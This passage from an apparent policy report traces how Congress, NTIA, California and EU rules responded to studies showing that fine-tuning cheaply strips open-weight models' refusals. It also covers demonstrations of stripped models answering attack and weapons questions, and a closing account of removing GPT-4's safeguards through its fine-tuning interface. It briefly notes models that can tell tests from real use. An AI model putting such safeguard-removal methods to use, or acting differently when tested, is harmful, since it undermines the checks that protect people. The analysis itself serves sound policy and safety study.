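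NTIA's monitoring plan was only a recommendation, and it depended on other agencies to build the capacity to carry it out. No agency appears to have announced adopting the whole plan or formally cancelling it, but the revocation removed the order that had commissioned the work and defined the models it covered.

NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. The institute's successor, CAISI, has continued some of the proposed work and now assesses open-weight models. It has compared GLM-5.2 with an earlier OpenAI model, which is the kind of measurement needed to track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

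A later order by President Trump also provides for government access before release. According to *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, a summary from the National Association of Manufacturers, companies could begin giving the administration access to powerful models a month in advance. An earlier version would have asked for up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A developer can't take back open weights once they are released, so that month would be its last chance to decide against releasing them.

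## The experiments in Congress and in Washington policy since 2023

Congress took up open-weight models more than a year before NTIA published its report, when none of the five fine-tuning studies existed. Lawmakers later learned that people can remove a model's safeguards, but they seldom learned it from the studies themselves. An advocate told senators about it at a closed meeting, and in 2026 researchers let members of the House type questions into models whose safeguards had been removed. By then the debate in Washington over open-weight models was mainly about China.

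### The 2023 letter to Meta

On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how the company had weighed the risk of releasing its first LLaMA model. They thought Meta should have expected the leak that followed, and wrote that the company "appears to have done little to restrict the model" from helping with crime. As an example, they said LLaMA had written a note from someone posing as a son who needs money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

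The senators objected that LLaMA lacked safeguards, and they did not discuss removing any. Their notes cite news stories, a Europol report and Meta's documents. But they wrote that companies can update and control closed models in response to abuse, and that open models "will always be available to bad actors". Both points later became central to the inherent-fragility argument. They also credited open models with helping outsiders find flaws and with keeping a few companies from dominating the field.

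One of the senators' nine questions was what Meta had done during and after training to ensure that LLaMA "could not be abused after it was released". Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 with extensive safety training, which seemed to be a good answer. That October, Qi and colleagues showed that this training could be undone with little effort. In hindsight, the senators asked a better question when they asked whether Meta had rules for keeping very capable models private.

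### Tristan Harris and Zuckerberg at the Senate forum

On September 13, 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, largely closed meetings at which executives, researchers and advocates briefed senators. More than two-thirds of the Senate attended. The speakers included Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises the technology industry.

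Tristan Harris said at the meeting that his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Washington Post based this account on two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, and the Press Herald reprinted its report.

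Other accounts differ in the details. Two senators who were present recalled that Zuckerberg had said a guide to making anthrax was available on YouTube, and that Tristan Harris had denied it. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, a partly machine-written summary of a Politico report, says that Zuckerberg found the information through a Google search and that the room laughed. The Post's report mentions neither the search nor the laughter, and Benzinga's summary is too weak a source to establish either.

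Tristan Harris had no published study to cite that day, since the first of the five studies appeared the following month. The studies soon confirmed the claim about removing safety measures, at a cost of $200 or less.

The claim about the weapon is much weaker, because the reports of the meeting do not mention any expert checking the instructions, and a model can produce instructions that sound confident but would fail in a laboratory. Amodei had told the Senate in July that AI tools at the time could fill in only some steps of bioweapons production, and unreliably. Llama 2 was less capable than the best closed models of that year, so it probably did not supply a complete and accurate method that was unavailable elsewhere.

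Zuckerberg reportedly replied that a model adds little marginal risk if it repeats information that is already public, and did not dispute that the safeguards could be removed. Testing that argument for these particular instructions would have required comparing the model's answer with what a determined person could find and piece together online. The senators heard two assertions, and the meeting then moved on to the next speaker, according to those present.

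In his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) named fine-tuning as one of Meta's safeguards, along with selecting training data and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Tristan Harris's team had probably undone that fine-tuning. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took a position between Harris's and Zuckerberg's. He told reporters that some models were fine to release openly, but that developers might not want to release some future ones and would need to evaluate them as they went.

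By the eighth forum, on December 6, four of the five studies were out. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) still said that competition in the open-source community could help advance safety and security controls, but only if leading developers took a more modular approach.

### Citations in Congress and the House task force

Congressional witnesses seem rarely to have cited any of the five studies by name. NTIA, which cited BadLlama, remains the clearest example of a federal body that did. The $200 figure also appeared in lobbying. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used it in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* to criticise Meta's tests of that model, released in July 2024. The group compared Meta to a batter who brags about hitting a home run off a T-ball stand. As far as it could tell, Meta had tested for help with dangerous tasks only in the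 version with its safety training intact. It saw no evidence that Meta had run a test on biological weapons with the guardrails removed.

This was a fair use of the experiments, because the group was asking only for a test of the altered model. Its complaint that Meta had not checked whether Llama 3.1 could help anyone make a weapon did not require proof that it could.

The House's bipartisan task force on AI, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, published its report in December 2024. In the chapter on open and closed systems, it concluded that open models encourage innovation and competition and that there was so far limited evidence for restricting them. The task force's 24 members held hearings and roundtables and consulted more than a hundred experts, but they did not test models with their safeguards removed.

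The conclusion was close to NTIA's and, like it, follows only if the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

### Altered copies under California's SB 1047

California's legislature dealt with altered models more directly than Congress did. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power and cost over $100 million. In its final form, the bill also covered "derivatives" of those models, including copies that other people had fine-tuned. A fine-tuned copy would have counted as a new model, with a new responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning used a very large amount of computing power and cost more than $10 million.

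Removing refusals costs far less than that. A copy with its refusals removed would therefore have remained a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a catastrophe. For example, if someone spent $200 removing a model's refusals and then used it to help make a weapon, a court could have asked whether the developer should have guarded against this before publishing the weights.

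This rule is hard for developers of open models to meet because they cannot supervise copies on other people's computers. Developers had to be able to shut their models down, but the legislature made one allowance by limiting this requirement to copies the developers controlled.

Supporters of open release could object that the rule made a developer answer for someone else's deliberate act. The best reply is that the act was foreseeable, and the experiments had made that very hard to deny by August 2024, when the bill passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it selected models by cost and size without considering whether people would use them in risky settings. He did not cite its treatment of altered copies as a reason.

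### Federal support for open weights in 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for "a supportive environment for open models". It left decisions about release to developers and argued that open weights help start-ups, researchers, and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside provider. It also argued that open models had strategic value because they might become global standards, and the administration wanted the leading ones to be American.

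The plan's passage on open weights does not mention that people can remove safeguards, but other parts of the plan address misuse. The administration proposed testing leading models for national-security risks and requiring federally funded institutions to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers. Such screening could still stop someone who had a model without safeguards, since a model cannot supply the physical material. The plan is therefore compatible with the marginal-risk view, although the administration did not present it as a response to the experiments.

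The strategic reason, that other countries will build on open models, proved important a year later. By that reasoning, a strong Chinese open model is a problem for the United States even if its safeguards are excellent.

### Lawmakers try stripped models

On April 22, 2026, members of the House tried models with their safeguards removed at a closed-door session on Capitol Hill. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a University of Nebraska at Omaha centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security, ran the session. NCITE (2026) reports that lawmakers and students asked the models about attacks, explosives and other violence, and that the models produced detailed answers.

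The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), which reproduces a news report on the session, adds that the models were both American and foreign and that the organisers concealed their names. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Gabe Evans, another Republican, said that models without safeguards had answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb. NCITE also told reporters that, in its research, it had asked two models to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, but the one with its refusals removed gave step-by-step instructions.

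This was the most direct presentation of safety removal that Congress had received, and it established that stripped models exist and that ordinary people can get them. Andrew Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how many were "readily off-the-shelf". But the news report gives no refusal rates, no measure of the models' general ability and no comparison with what a search engine would find. That comparison matters because an encyclopedia can also describe how a nuclear bomb works. In the demonstration, as in most of the published studies, an answer counted whether or not it would have worked. The demonstration was also harder to check than those studies, because nobody outside it knew which models were used.

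The committee invited the researchers back on September 1 to show the models to all of Congress. NCITE's September account (2026) describes seven laptop stations on topics including propaganda, choosing targets and predicting an attack's outcome. One congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack and then asked the model, "Should I do this?" It answered that he should. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at Homeland Security, said that typing the questions oneself was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". He is probably right, which also means that a vivid exchange may persuade people more than a careful measurement would.

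NCITE says that no "abliterated" models existed in 2023 and that there are now more than 5,000. The growth is real, but abliteration dates only from 2024, and people were already sharing unrestricted versions of Llama 2 made by other means before then.

Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, opened a joint investigation that April into the security risks of adopting AI models developed in China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), although the demonstration had included American models with their safeguards removed.

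### Copying becomes the main complaint

On the day of the first demonstration, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, focused on distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one. She cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. The White House also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, in a memo mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

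At a hearing on June 4, Ogles connected this complaint to safeguards (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He warned that a hostile country could copy an American model, remove its protections and publish the result "with the safety switches turned off". Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said that distillation passes on a model's abilities "without any safeguards attached". Neither man cited a study in his opening statement.

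Their claim about distillation differs from the finding of the fine-tuning studies, though the two sound similar. In the studies, a user downloads a model that refuses harmful requests and retrains it until it stops refusing. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a closed model and uses them to train its own. The original company's filters and account bans don't cover the new model, which refuses only what its own developer trains it to refuse. A Chinese company could add thorough safety training to a distilled model, and an American company could leave it out of a model trained from scratch. If either company released the weights, anyone could remove whatever refusals the model had.

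Toner was also more cautious than Ogles about how much distillation explains. She told the Judiciary Committee that distillation "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale" and was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese companies kept up. She called their scientists innovative. She noted that someone who stole a model's weights could modify it freely, but she was discussing the protection of trade secrets.

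Ogles's remedy was for American open-weight models to compete with the Chinese ones, which he worried would spread censorship, uncertain security and dependence on China. American open models might well be better on all three counts, but users could strip their refusals too, so removable safeguards were clearly not his main concern.

### The dispute over a ban

Washington's most drastic restriction on AI models in 2026 applied to closed American models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide.

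That summer, Moonshot AI's new open-weight model, Kimi K3, led officials to consider barring Chinese open models. On July 24, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other companies published a letter against curbs, titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the following weekend. The letter later had more than 50 signatories.

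Anthropic had not signed, and some people accused it of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei denied this and asked for safety testing. He also wanted controls on chip exports and action against industrial-scale distillation, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026). Both measures are meant to limit China's ability to build strong models, and neither would make the safeguards on a published model harder to remove.

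The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta was about to release new open models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg used the August 10 launch to criticise American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". Low prices were much of the Chinese models' appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food-delivery company, planned to move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they were much cheaper, while keeping its most sensitive work with an American provider. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures cited by Hall.

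In an August 2026 letter to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, among others, some senators said the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" increased the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models. CyberScoop reports two of their examples: the share price of a Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist nearly doubled while the export controls on Anthropic were in force, and Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese open model after the break-in to its systems.

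The models' Chinese origin was the main reason for the proposed ban. The best evidence is that officials were considering a ban on Chinese models, not on open models in general. If removable safeguards had been the deciding concern, officials would have had the same reason to act against gpt-oss, an American model whose refusals OpenAI itself had almost eliminated in a test. A ban on Chinese models would also have left criminals free to use a Llama model with its safeguards removed.

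Commercial rivalry is harder to separate from Chinese origin. Officials worried about Chinese models partly because the models were cheap and good enough to win customers, and American companies cared for the same reason. Rivalry explains much of which side companies took, but OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they make most of their AI money from closed models.

People on both sides accepted that safeguards could be removed, but this was a secondary point in the debate. Hedlin, who opposes a ban, agrees that users can often remove guardrails easily, but argues that if America withdrew, the world would be left with Chinese models that might be more dangerous. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and to favour such models in some of its purchasing. He also thinks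 a country with its own advanced open models could more easily agree on common safety rules with China, because both sides would be giving something up.

Hedlin also proposes that American closed-model companies sell American open-model developers the right to distil their models. This is technically the same practice that Ogles and Meserole complained about, except that American developers would do the copying and would pay for it. They would again get the abilities without the original safeguards and would have to add their own.

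### What the bills and rules depended on

Several federal measures would have restricted AI models or their use. The table shows what brought a model or a user within each one.

| Measure | What it would do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act, 2024 | Let the Commerce Department license exports of AI systems | Risk to national security |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | License exports of the most powerful closed models' weights | Computing used in training; open weights exempt |
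| Hawley's bill on decoupling from China, January 2025 | Ban imports of Chinese AI technology | Chinese origin |
| No Adversarial AI Act, June 2025 | Keep certain foreign AI out of federal agencies | Origin in China or another adversary |
| Commerce directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | License foreign access to two closed models | The user's nationality |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Measure cyber capabilities and arrange voluntary early access | Capability |

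None of them depends on how easily people can remove a model's safeguards, and apparently no federal bill or rule pending in December 2026 does either. Hawley's change of focus is typical. In 2023 he asked why LLaMA had so few protections, but by 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he was proposing to keep Chinese AI out of the country.

A rule based on capability could still take the experiments into account if testers removed a model's refusals before measuring what it could do. Ogles did not mention any such step when he summarised the June 2026 order at the hearing.

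Open models pose a further difficulty for export controls because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam argues that the controls can still reduce the risk after that, but only at the right chokepoints. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department moved to rescind in May 2025, would have required a company to get a licence to send a very powerful closed model's weights to most countries, but not to publish them for everyone to download.

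## The experiments in European and international policy

While officials in Washington argued about where models came from, the European Union was applying its AI Act, which classifies models mainly by how much computing was used to train them. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. Open models are exempt from some of these duties unless they are among the most powerful. The Act lists removable safeguards as a factor in risk but cites no study. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who removes a model's safeguards will rarely take on any duties for the modified model.

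### Relief for open models

*Article 53* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence has to meet only the last two requirements. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there.

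The Commission, which enforces these rules, justifies the relief in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on the grounds that open models help research and innovation, and that a developer that publishes the weights and information about the model has already provided much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to provide. Article 53 doesn't require the developer of an ordinary closed model to train it to refuse anything, so the relief doesn't exempt open models from such a duty. The safety-removal experiments are therefore no argument against this relief.

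The licence has to let anyone use, change and share the model. Llama 2's licence probably fails this test, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, and the Commission gives such limits as an example of a disqualifying term. A licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. Özcan and colleagues point out that such terms are hard to enforce, citing allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

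### When a model presents systemic risk

The relief does not extend to models that the Act classes as having "systemic risk", broadly those as capable as the most advanced models. *Recital 104*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's binding articles, states that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that their developers must test them, including adversarially, and assess and reduce the risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though this protection serves little purpose once anyone can download the weights.

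The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For many language models, the Commission accepts an estimate of six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about a twelfth of the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, which overtook the best American open models in late 2024, is also below the threshold. It uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

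A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification, but it has to supply the evidence, whereas NTIA's default put the burden on those who wanted restrictions. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for leaving a model out of the category.

President Biden's 2023 order took the same approach when it defined dual-use models without regard to their safeguards. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the developer must keep assessing and reducing. Its reason is not that people can remove safeguards from open models, since the rule covers closed models too. But the rule does prevent a developer from escaping the stricter duties by training its model to refuse.

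### Removable safeguards in the 2023 negotiations

The EU AI Act's clearest reference to safety removal is in Recital 110, which lists "release and distribution strategies, the potential to remove guardrails and other factors" among the influences on systemic risk. The recital makes this general claim without citing a source, which is normal for recitals.

The studies came too late for most of the negotiations. The European Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023, nearly four months before Qi and colleagues published. Two prominent appeals for open-source AI also came before the experiments. LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes training data, wrote to the Parliament in April, and GitHub, Hugging Face and other organisations published a joint paper in July.

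Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on December 9, when four of the five studies were out. At least part of Recital 110 seems to date from the preceding weeks, because its phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" matches the declaration that governments signed at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park on November 1. Its drafters could therefore have known about the experiments, but the wording is too general to show whether they relied on those, on the paper by Seger and colleagues, or on the well-known case of Stable Diffusion's deleted filter.

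The recital also has little effect on which models face the stricter duties. The criteria for designating a model, in an annex to the Act, include its size, training data, computing, abilities and number of users, but not how easily people can remove its safeguards. Once a model is in the category, its developer has to consider removal when assessing it.

### Testing under the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of testing to a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and published on July 10, 2025. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it doesn't require developers of smaller open models to run any tests.

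The Code comes close to requiring signatories to test an open model with its safeguards removed, but does not say so explicitly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix: tests must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the best current methods, and must match what potential misusers could do. Fine-tuning is one of the examples. If a criminal with $200 can remove an open model's refusals, a test that leaves those refusals in place does not match what that criminal can do.

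Developers could object that fine-tuning is only one example, alongside others such as better prompts and tools, and that they may choose among them. That defence would be reasonable for a closed model without a fine-tuning interface, but much weaker for a model with published weights.

The Code also provides for independent outside testers, who must receive adequate access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this includes access to the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find suitable testers after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal because the Commission expects the supply of testers to take time to develop.

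Another provision requires safeguards to be robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Refusals like Llama 2's would fail this test in an open-weight model, so a signatory would need a stronger safeguard or evidence that the model is acceptably safe without one.

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, has turned the Code into a template for company policies. Under METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a company releases a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. For an open-weight model, the company should base that judgement on the version with its safeguards removed. However, the judgement is the company's own, and the Code sets no common level of danger above which weights must stay private.

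The template also applies a form of marginal-risk reasoning by requiring a company to protect its unreleased weights against theft only if the model is at least as capable as the open-weight models already available. This is sensible in a single case, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than those available for free. But the baseline moves here too, because each stronger open release lowers the level of protection that closed models need.

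According to the Code, misuse is difficult to monitor once the weights are public, so it can place fewer demands on an open developer after release. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, committed to the Code, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act. The European Commission expects such a company to explain how its measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

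### The one-third rule and a $200 run

The Act recognises that people can fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the person who does so becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes its "provider", the Act's term for the responsible developer, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

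Safety removal falls far below this line. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. At $1.50 an hour, the rate that Gade and colleagues assumed, $200 would buy about 133 hours of chip time. A chip running at half of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second, as in one of the Commission's examples, would perform about 7.2 × 10^19 operations in that time.

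| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion weights × 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 8.4 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| $200 of chip time | 133 hours × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion × 0.5 | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The threshold is about 3,900 times the computing that $200 would buy, so reaching it would cost roughly $780,000 at the same rate. The estimate for the original training is sound, because the same method applied to Meta's reported 1,720,320 chip-hours gives 9.3 × 10²³ operations, well within the 30 percent error that the Commission allows. Even if cheaper chips let $200 buy ten times as much computing, the run would fall short of the threshold by a factor of nearly 400.

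The Commission has a fallback threshold for people who neither know nor can estimate how much computing the original model took. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10²³ operations, where 10²³ is the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The $200 run also falls short of this threshold, by a factor of about 460.

A relative threshold is sensible for most modifications. Training a large model on a given set of examples takes more computing than training a small one, so people who adapt large models would reach a fixed limit sooner. The Commission also wanted to spare the many businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and it admits that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

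Compute is a poor measure of a change in safety. If a model has dangerous abilities, removing its refusals could significantly change its systemic risk while using little compute, and such a change in risk is one of the Commission's grounds for treating the modifier as a provider. The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could in principle decide that a modification using little compute was significant. That looks unlikely, because its *General FAQ* says developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with exceeding the one-third compute threshold.

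### Who is responsible for a stripped model

Under the EU AI Act, nobody has to assess what Llama 2 can be used for once its refusals are removed. The person who removes them stays far below the threshold at which someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. Meta is responsible for the original model, but Llama 2 is also far below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so Meta has only the general duties on documentation and copyright. Because Meta released Llama 2 before August 2025, it has until August 2, 2027 to meet them.

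Someone who spent the $780,000 to cross the threshold would become a provider, but would only have to document the modification and the data used for it, and comply with copyright rules. They would not have to restore the model's refusals. A hobbyist who shares a model with its refusals removed for free might not come under these rules, since the Act's definition of making a model available refers to "a commercial activity".

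A business that sells a product built on a stripped model is in a different position. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company that makes modest changes to a model and offers it as a chatbot is still responsible for the chatbot as an AI system. Criminal and liability law also continue to apply, unaffected by the Commission's guidelines.

The original developer of a systemic-risk model keeps more of the responsibility. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. But a developer can easily foresee that someone will spend $200 to remove refusals, because researchers have done it repeatedly and published the results. By the Commission's reasoning, the developer should consider refusal removal in its assessment before release.

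The developer has limited options afterwards. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that the Act doesn't oblige people who modify a model to tell the original provider anything. Orrick recommends contracts that require licensees to report their modifications and allow audits. That may work with a corporate customer, but a developer can't audit thousands of anonymous downloaders.

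Like the EU rules, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for cheaply altered copies of its model. But SB 1047 would have required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, while the EU rules mainly require it to assess and reduce the risks of its own model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

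Recalling an open-weight model does little, because a recall doesn't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. The power to require changes before release is much more useful, if the Commission learns about the model in time. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says that technical discussions with companies are its first choice and that it may use its formal powers if they are not enough. Wilson Sonsini notes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that other European bodies, including the EU's data protection board and fundamental rights agency, have pressed for strong enforcement.

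The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for companies that signed the Code of Practice on whether they follow the code. For an open-weight model, that could include checking whether the developer's tests matched what people who fine-tune the weights can do.

### Britain from Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

Britain has no comparable law but has influenced policy through the Bletchley summit, a research institute and an international scientific report. The government published its discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, on October 25, 2023. The studies by Qi's and Yang's teams had come out about three weeks earlier, but the two Palisade papers, with the $200 figure, did not appear until October 31. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at the summit covers deliberate misuse but does not mention open weights or the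 removal of safeguards.

A House of Lords committee saw a credible security risk in the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models, but thought that banning them would be disproportionate and probably ineffective (*Large language models and generative AI*, February 2, 2024). Its report quoted evidence from Google DeepMind that once a model is openly available, people can get around any safeguards and the spread of its capabilities is irreversible. This was testimony from a company with an interest in the subject, not an experimental result. Google released open-weight models, called Gemma, later in February 2024.

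The Lords asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to find ways to track models after release and to review whether some types of model could safely have their weights published. They also wanted a concerted effort to monitor the cumulative effects of open releases, which avoids the moving-baseline problem in NTIA's approach.

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has treated weak safeguards mainly as a research problem. It tracks how far open models trail closed ones, and in 2025 its researchers worked with the nonprofit EleutherAI on safeguards that would be harder to train away. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Britain lacked a specific framework for open-weight models. They expected an AI bill that year, but the government did not introduce one.

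### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The AI Security Institute runs the report's secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, but the writers control the content.

The report's first full edition discussed open weights in its chapter on risks, while the second, by Bengio and colleagues, puts them under risk management, next to technical safeguards. The second edition treats it as established that people can remove safeguards, and focuses more on how developers and governments can respond.

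The report's list of contributors is good evidence that there is little dispute over the basic finding. The writing group includes Elizabeth Seger and Stephen Casper, who led papers on the dangers of releasing weights, and Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who are listed first and second on the main paper on marginal risk. Arvind Narayanan, who argued alongside Kapoor that safety is not a property of the model, was a senior adviser. The report doesn't necessarily represent the views of each contributor, but researchers from both sides were able to work on the same account of the evidence.

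Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer of open weights in the same position could not rely on filters or account bans.

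Testing a model stripped of its refusals may also miss dangerous abilities before release, because the same report describes models that can tell a test from real use. A stripped model no longer openly declines questions, but that does not guarantee it will show everything it can do.

Developers outside Europe and America use the report too. Tse and colleagues, who wrote the risk framework for the Chinese company Z.ai, cite it for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Their framework also includes the finding that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken safeguards, which NTIA left out. But they qualify the low costs reported for Llama 2, because running and fine-tuning the largest current models takes substantial computing and expertise. They therefore expect this risk to come mainly from well-resourced groups, though they acknowledge that one such group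 could share its altered version with everyone else.

Diplomatic statements have been less specific. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration in favour of open-source AI, but Britain and the United States did not sign. Özcan and colleagues criticise the declaration for not distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small marginal increases in risk can add up over successive releases. The EU's rules don't fully guard against this. The European Commission defines the most capable models by comparison with the current best, and says that the threshold will change as capabilities increase. A developer could therefore argue that its open model no longer belongs in the strictest category because closed models have become more capable, even if a copy with its safeguards removed could do as much harm as before.

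## Whether closed models are any harder to strip

The case against open release depends on safeguards holding up better in closed models. If they are just as easy to remove from closed models, the safety-removal experiments show a weakness of AI models in general and are no special reason to keep weights private. Qi and colleagues raised this possibility in October 2023, when they removed most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20. Within weeks, another team did much the same to GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

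### GPT-4 through its fine-tuning interface

Zhan, Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Stanford ran the tests in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) in collaboration with OpenAI, but they never had GPT-4's weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning interface allowed them only to upload pairs of prompts and answers and choose the number of training passes over them.

Three undergraduates wrote 78 prompts that broke OpenAI's usage policy, and the team added the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. It set aside 59 of these prompts for testing and used a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without refusals to answer the rest. After discarding the answers that were not harmful, the team had 340 prompt-answer pairs for training.

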